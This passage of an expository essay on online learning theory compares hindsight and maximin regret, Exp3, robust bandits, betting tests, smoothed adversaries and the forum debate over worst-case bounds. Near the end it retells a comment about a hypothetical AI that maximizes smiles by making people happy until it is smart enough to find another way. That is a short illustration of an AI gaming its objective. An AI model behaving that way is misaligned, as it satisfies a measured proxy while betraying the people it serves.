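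The bound of 0.7 may also be false. If the even bits are fair coin tosses, a player who keeps following the maximin rule earns only 0.55 per round, less than the 0.6 they would earn by always abstaining. The hindsight learner still earns within 0.01 of 0.6 per round.

A betting test can detect this error. Forecaster sells tickets at 0.3 that pay 1 if an even bit is 0, and sells none for odd rounds. A Skeptic who suspects that the true rate is 0.5 can buy enough tickets to multiply its capital by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 after a 0 and by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 after a 1. If the suspicion is right, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of

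½ ln 1.67 + ½ ln 0.71 = 0.087

per even round. Since ln 100 is 4.6, Skeptic needs about 53 even rounds to multiply its capital by 100. The time varies a lot. After 53 even rounds, the capital is between about 5 and 2,200 in roughly two games out of three. If the bound of 0.7 is true, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 per cent, by Ville's inequality.

While Skeptic gathers this evidence, the player loses about 5 in total by betting on 1 instead of abstaining. Smaller errors take longer to find. If the true rate is 0.68, even the best bet needs about 4,900 even-numbered rounds to find the error, but the player then earns only 0.01 less per round than the promised 0.65. Skeptic's capital is evidence about the hypothesis and does not guarantee any payoff in the original game.

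Forecasts can connect the two. Betting on 1 is the best action if the forecast chance of a 1 is above 0.6, betting on 0 is best if it is below 0.4, and abstaining is best in between. Perdomo and Recht write that in defensive forecasting the game against Nature "collapses into simple bookkeeping". Here the forecaster needs separate records for even and odd rounds, and for different forecasts within each. Without the separation by forecast, the forecaster could pass the calibration test by repeating the previous even bit, and a player who acted on such forecasts would win 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the even bets, which is worse than abstaining. With it, the test keeps the even forecasts near 0.7, and the player bets on 1.

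### A reaction that hindsight regret misses

Now suppose that abstaining in an even round raises the reward for abstaining in the next odd round from 0.6 to 1. The even bits are 1 with probability 0.7, and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. A learner who bets on 1 in even rounds and abstains in odd ones gets an average reward of 0.65 per round.

This learner has no hindsight regret when each round is judged separately. In even rounds it bets and gets 0.7, while abstaining would have given 0.6. In odd rounds it abstains and gets only 0.6, because it has just placed a bet, but either bet would have given 0.5. Yet a player who always abstains gets 0.6 in even rounds and 1 in odd rounds, an average of 0.80 compared with the learner's 0.65. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's policy regret is about 1,500.

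Replacing hindsight regret with maximin regret does not help. A hypothesis that describes one round at a time can only leave open whether abstaining in an odd round yields 0.6 or 1. The worst case is 0.6, so the maximin value is again 0.65.

The solution is to treat each even round and the odd round after it as a single unit of play. The nine parity rules become nine arms, and always abstaining earns 1.6 per pair, whatever the learner does in other pairs. Both benchmarks now include the reaction. A learner who knows nothing about the reaction can run Exp3, the bandit version of exponential weights, on the pairs. For 5,000 pairs, its regret is at most

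2 × √(2 × 9 × 5,000 × ln 9) = 889,

where the factor of 2 allows for payoffs of up to 2 per pair. The learner therefore earns at least 0.71 per round on average.

Each pair must start with an even round. If it starts with an odd one, the reaction carries over into the next pair, and switching to abstention in a single pair still looks like a mistake. A learner who doesn't know where to start can use longer blocks. In a block of 20 rounds that starts with an odd one, always abstaining earns at least 0.78 per round. But Exp3 then has fewer blocks to learn from, and its regret bound is 0.28 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.03 over a million.

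If a reaction can last forever, no block is long enough to outlast it. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to act when such traps may exist.

### From hindsight regret to maximin regret

With finitely many arms, a bound on hindsight regret is also a bound on maximin regret, because always pulling the best arm under the true hypothesis earns at least T × V*, where V* is the maximin value. This argument still needs care, because Nature in a robust bandit may respond to the arm the learner has just picked, whereas Exp3's guarantee requires Nature to fix every arm's reward before the learner's random draw.

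These conditions are compatible, because a response to the arm is just a list with one entry per arm. Given the history before round t, Nature's strategy specifies a distribution for each arm x, and this distribution belongs to the credal set that the true hypothesis h* assigns to x. Draw one outcome from each of these distributions in advance, and let rₜ(x) be the resulting reward. The learner then picks an arm xₜ and sees only that arm's outcome. Its experience has the same probabilities as before, so Exp3's bound R applies:

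E[Σ rₜ(xₜ)] ≥ max over x of E[Σ rₜ(x)] − R.

The best arm under h* earns at least T × V*, so the maximum is also at least T × V*, and the maximin regret is at most R.

The same bound holds if the best choice is a mixture of finitely many actions, as in matching pennies, and Nature cannot see the random draw. This is because the best single action in hindsight does at least as well as any fixed mixture.

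Exp3 needs no list of hypotheses and never uses credal sets, so its guarantee covers every robust model of the same arms at once, including the hypothesis that odd bits are always 1. Kosoy and Pathak use this reduction to settle the case with finitely many arms.

The converse is false. Abstaining in every odd round has no maximin regret under the original hypothesis, but if all odd bits are 1, its hindsight regret grows by 0.4 in every odd round.

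### Where the implication stops helping

The implication remains true for any finite number of arms, but the bound may be useless. Suppose a reaction can extend over 20 rounds, so that the unit of play is a block of 20. If the player considers every fixed list of 20 actions, there are 3²⁰ arms, or about 3.5 billion. Exp3's regret bound falls below the trivial one only after about 150 billion blocks. The number of arms is a problem only because the player cannot tell what the untried lists would have earned. Without a reaction, the player could calculate every list's payoff from the bits, and exponential weights would have regret of at most 331 over 10,000 rounds.

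A robust model can use the structure of the reaction. Here a state with two values is enough to record whether the player abstained in the last even round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for robust Markov decision processes from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* is about 98√T with 20 steps, two states and three actions. This falls below T after roughly 10,000 blocks.

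Some problems with infinitely many arms can be reduced to finitely many. In Kosoy and Pathak's linear setting, arms are points in space. Nature can respond to an arm halfway between two others with the average of its worst responses to those two. The middle arm's worst-case reward is therefore never higher than the average of the other two, so the best arm can always be a corner of the set of arms. A simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 corners, and Kosoy and Pathak point out that running Exp3 on them gives regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms. But a cube in 20 dimensions has over a million corners, and Exp3's bound is useless for the first 29 million rounds. On a ball, every boundary point counts as a corner, so infinitely many arms remain.

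Low hindsight regret is also possible with infinitely many arms if the reward varies regularly with the arm. Kosoy cites a bound of order D√(T ln T) for rewards that are linear in the arm's D coordinates, even if the linear function changes from round to round. In Kosoy's robust bandits, as in the traffic example, only the credal sets have to vary regularly with the arm.

As an extreme example, suppose the arms are the numbers between 0 and 1. One secret arm always gives a reward of 1, and every other arm gives 0.65. If Nature picks the secret arm uniformly at random, the learner will almost surely never find it, so its hindsight regret is 0.35 per round. But under the hypothesis that every arm gives at least 0.65, its maximin regret is zero.

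This is an advantage only because the hypothesis omits the secret arm. If the class also contained, for each arm, the hypothesis that this arm pays 1, maximin regret would grow by 0.35 per round too. Maximin regret makes such problems manageable by not counting missed opportunities that the learner's hypotheses do not describe.

The implication can also give a looser bound than necessary. If a gap separates the hypotheses, maximin regret may grow only as ln T. Adversarial bandits have no logarithmic bound on hindsight regret, as Kosoy notes, so this improvement has to come from the hypotheses.

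### Nature with limited freedom

Smoothed adversaries lie between a Nature that may do anything and one that always draws from the same distribution. A smoothed adversary may choose a new distribution in every round, but the distribution's density relative to a fixed base distribution must not exceed 1/σ. If σ is 1, only the base distribution is allowed, and as σ approaches 0 the restriction disappears. In the betting game, with a fair coin as the base and σ = 0.625, the chance of a 1 must stay between 0.2 and 0.8.

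This restriction defeats the strategy that made threshold rules unlearnable, in which Nature kept placing the next input in the middle of a shrinking interval and the learner was wrong half the time. If the density of each input can be at most 10, then after ten halvings the next input lands in the remaining interval with probability at most 1 per cent. The learner can now replace the infinite class with a grid of 10,001 thresholds. Over 1,000 rounds, exponential weights has regret of at most 68 against the best threshold on the grid. The best threshold overall makes only a handful fewer mistakes than the best on the grid, because few inputs fall between neighbouring grid points.

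The distributions allowed by a given σ form a credal set, so a smoothed adversary is a special case of Nature in a robust bandit. Kosoy and Pathak list two differences between the theories. The learner in smoothed analysis knows the credal set in advance, whereas a robust learner has to learn it. Smoothed analysis also measures regret against the best hypothesis in hindsight, which is a harder benchmark. These differences are connected, because a learner that already knows the credal set and can calculate the best worst-case action has no maximin regret from the first round on, and has something left to learn only under the hindsight benchmark.

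*Minimax Optimal Quantile and Semi-Adversarial Regret via Root-Logarithmic Regularizers* (Negrea, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2021) studies a case even closer to robust bandits. Nature chooses each round's distribution of losses from a fixed convex set that the learner does not know, but the benchmark is the best expert in hindsight. The regret guarantee depends on how many experts are best for at least one distribution in the set, and on how far the others fall short.

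In the even rounds of the betting game, betting on 1 is best under every allowed distribution, and abstaining is at least 0.1 worse. If the chance of a 1 is exactly 0.7, the probability that abstaining has the better record after n even rounds is at most exp(−0.02n). A learner who chooses between these two actions by their past record therefore has a total regret of only about 5, however long the game lasts. In odd rounds, each of the three actions is best for some distribution, so regret may grow as √T. Negrea and colleagues construct a learner that adapts to such differences. In long games, its regret is within a constant factor of the best achievable by someone who knew the number of competitive experts and the gap to the rest.

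### The guarantees side by side

The table leaves out constants and, in the last three rows, logarithms.

| Theory | Who moves | What must be true | Benchmark | Rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's decision problem | Nature picks a distribution once, then the experimenter applies a rule to the data | The distribution is in Ω | Smallest worst-case risk | None, as there is one decision | Search for a least favourable prior |
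| Expert advice | Nature sets all losses without seeing the learner's current draw | Losses are bounded | Best expert in hindsight | √(T ln N) | N weights per round |
| Exp3 | As above, but the learner sees one loss | Losses are bounded | Best arm in hindsight | √(KT ln K) | K weights per round |
| Testing by betting | Forecaster sets prices, Skeptic bets, Reality decides | Skeptic never risks debt | Starting capital | Exponential growth if Skeptic bets well against a constant error | One update per betting strategy |
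| Defensive forecasting | Skeptic announces stakes, Forecaster a price, Reality the outcome | Stakes are continuous in the price | Skeptic's tests | Test errors of order √T | Search for a zero in each round |
| Smoothed adversary | Nature picks from a known set | The density limit holds | Best expert in hindsight | √T for thresholds | Efficient if a routine can find the best hypothesis for given data |
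| Robust linear bandit | Learner picks an arm, then Nature picks from that arm's credal set | The class contains a true hypothesis | Maximin value | √T | Polynomial for balls, NP-hard for slight generalizations |
| Betting market with E2D | As above | The class contains a true hypothesis | Maximin value | √T for linear bandits and robust Markov decision processes | No efficient method known |

A player can check some of the assumptions in the third column before the game, such as whether losses are bounded or stakes are continuous. The assumption that a class contains a true hypothesis is a claim about the world, which a betting test may refute but cannot confirm.

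### The dispute over worst-case bounds

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, have argued since 2008 over whether worst-case bounds are informative. The argument began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, which discusses the bound of 2.41 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes for a deterministic learner and the better bound for a randomized one. Yudkowsky doubted that the improvement really came from randomness.

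A comment in *Seq Rerun The Weighted Majority Algorithm* correctly notes that the deterministic bound can be uninformative. If one predictor is right 59 times in 100 and the other always predicts the opposite, the bound allows 2.41 × (41 + 1) ≈ 101 mistakes in 100 trials. But a randomized learner using exponential weights with a suitable learning rate makes at most 41 + √(50 ln 2) ≈ 47 mistakes on average, slightly better than guessing.

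*Can Noise Have Power* traces part of the disagreement to the meaning of "worst case". It distinguishes three kinds of environment. A benign environment takes no account of the player's algorithm, an adversary knows the algorithm but not the player's random draws, and an "omega" knows both. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve "worst case" for omega, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the adversary worth studying.

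The choice affects what the player should do. Suppose the player gets only 0.4 for abstaining in an odd round. Against an adversary, the player should choose a bet by tossing a coin, which yields 0.5 on average. Against omega every bet loses, so the player should abstain. In a benign environment where both bits are equally likely, any bet yields 0.5 on average, so tossing a coin doesn't help. Randomization therefore helps only if something in the environment can predict the player's method but not the coin. That may be true of a rival in a market, but it is implausible for the weather.

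*A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* defends regret bounds on other grounds. Its example is a gambler who sees other people's bets before each horse race and wants to do almost as well as the best of them. With a billion people to follow, the regret bound falls to 0.1 per race after about 1,000 races, whatever process produces the results. The essay also argues that a regret bound gives a good result if at least one model in the class predicts well, while the Bayesian guarantee of optimality assumes that the prior generated the data, which is rarely true.

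This comparison is fair, but a class of experts that is sure to contain a good predictor may be too large to give a useful bound, as with the rules that use many past digits. In the extreme case, every possible sequence of T bits is an expert, and the bound is √((T/2) × T ln 2) = 0.59T, which is worse than the T/2 mistakes expected from guessing.

*Adversarial Bandit Is Not Statistics Problem* replies that defeating an omniscient adversary is a problem in game theory, so success at it doesn't support any school of statistics. This separation between the two fields is hard to defend because Wald had already treated statistics as a game. The adversary is also not omniscient, since it does not know the learner's next draw.

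Bounds can also be a poor guide to which algorithm works better. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband proposed Game UCB, an optimistic algorithm for zero-sum games with unknown payoffs, which Kosoy also describes. For two moves per player, payoffs between −1 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, its regret bound is about 3,600, while Exp3's is 333. Yet O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband found that Game UCB did better than Exp3 in many experiments. A bound limits how badly an algorithm can do, but its regret may be far below that bound in the problems people face.

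The most serious objection is that an average can hide losses. The lecture slides *Adversarial Online Learning* ask whether a regret bound should console Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food from the farmer every morning until the farmer wrings its neck. A chicken that always predicts food makes one mistake, as does the expert that always predicts food, so its hindsight regret is zero. A comment under *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* gives a similar example, in which an AI that maximizes smiles does so by making people happy in every observed case, until it becomes smart enough to find another way.

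Regret bounds assume that losses have a known range and that the learner can go on playing after a mistake. If the loss in one round can be 1,000 instead of 1, the bound of 105 for the nine parity rules becomes 105,000, which doesn't protect against a single disaster. A robust learner can do better if it has a safe action and a hypothesis that allows for the dangerous outcome, but it may then give up reward in a safe world, as the infra-Bayesian agent did in Aryal and colleagues' experiment.
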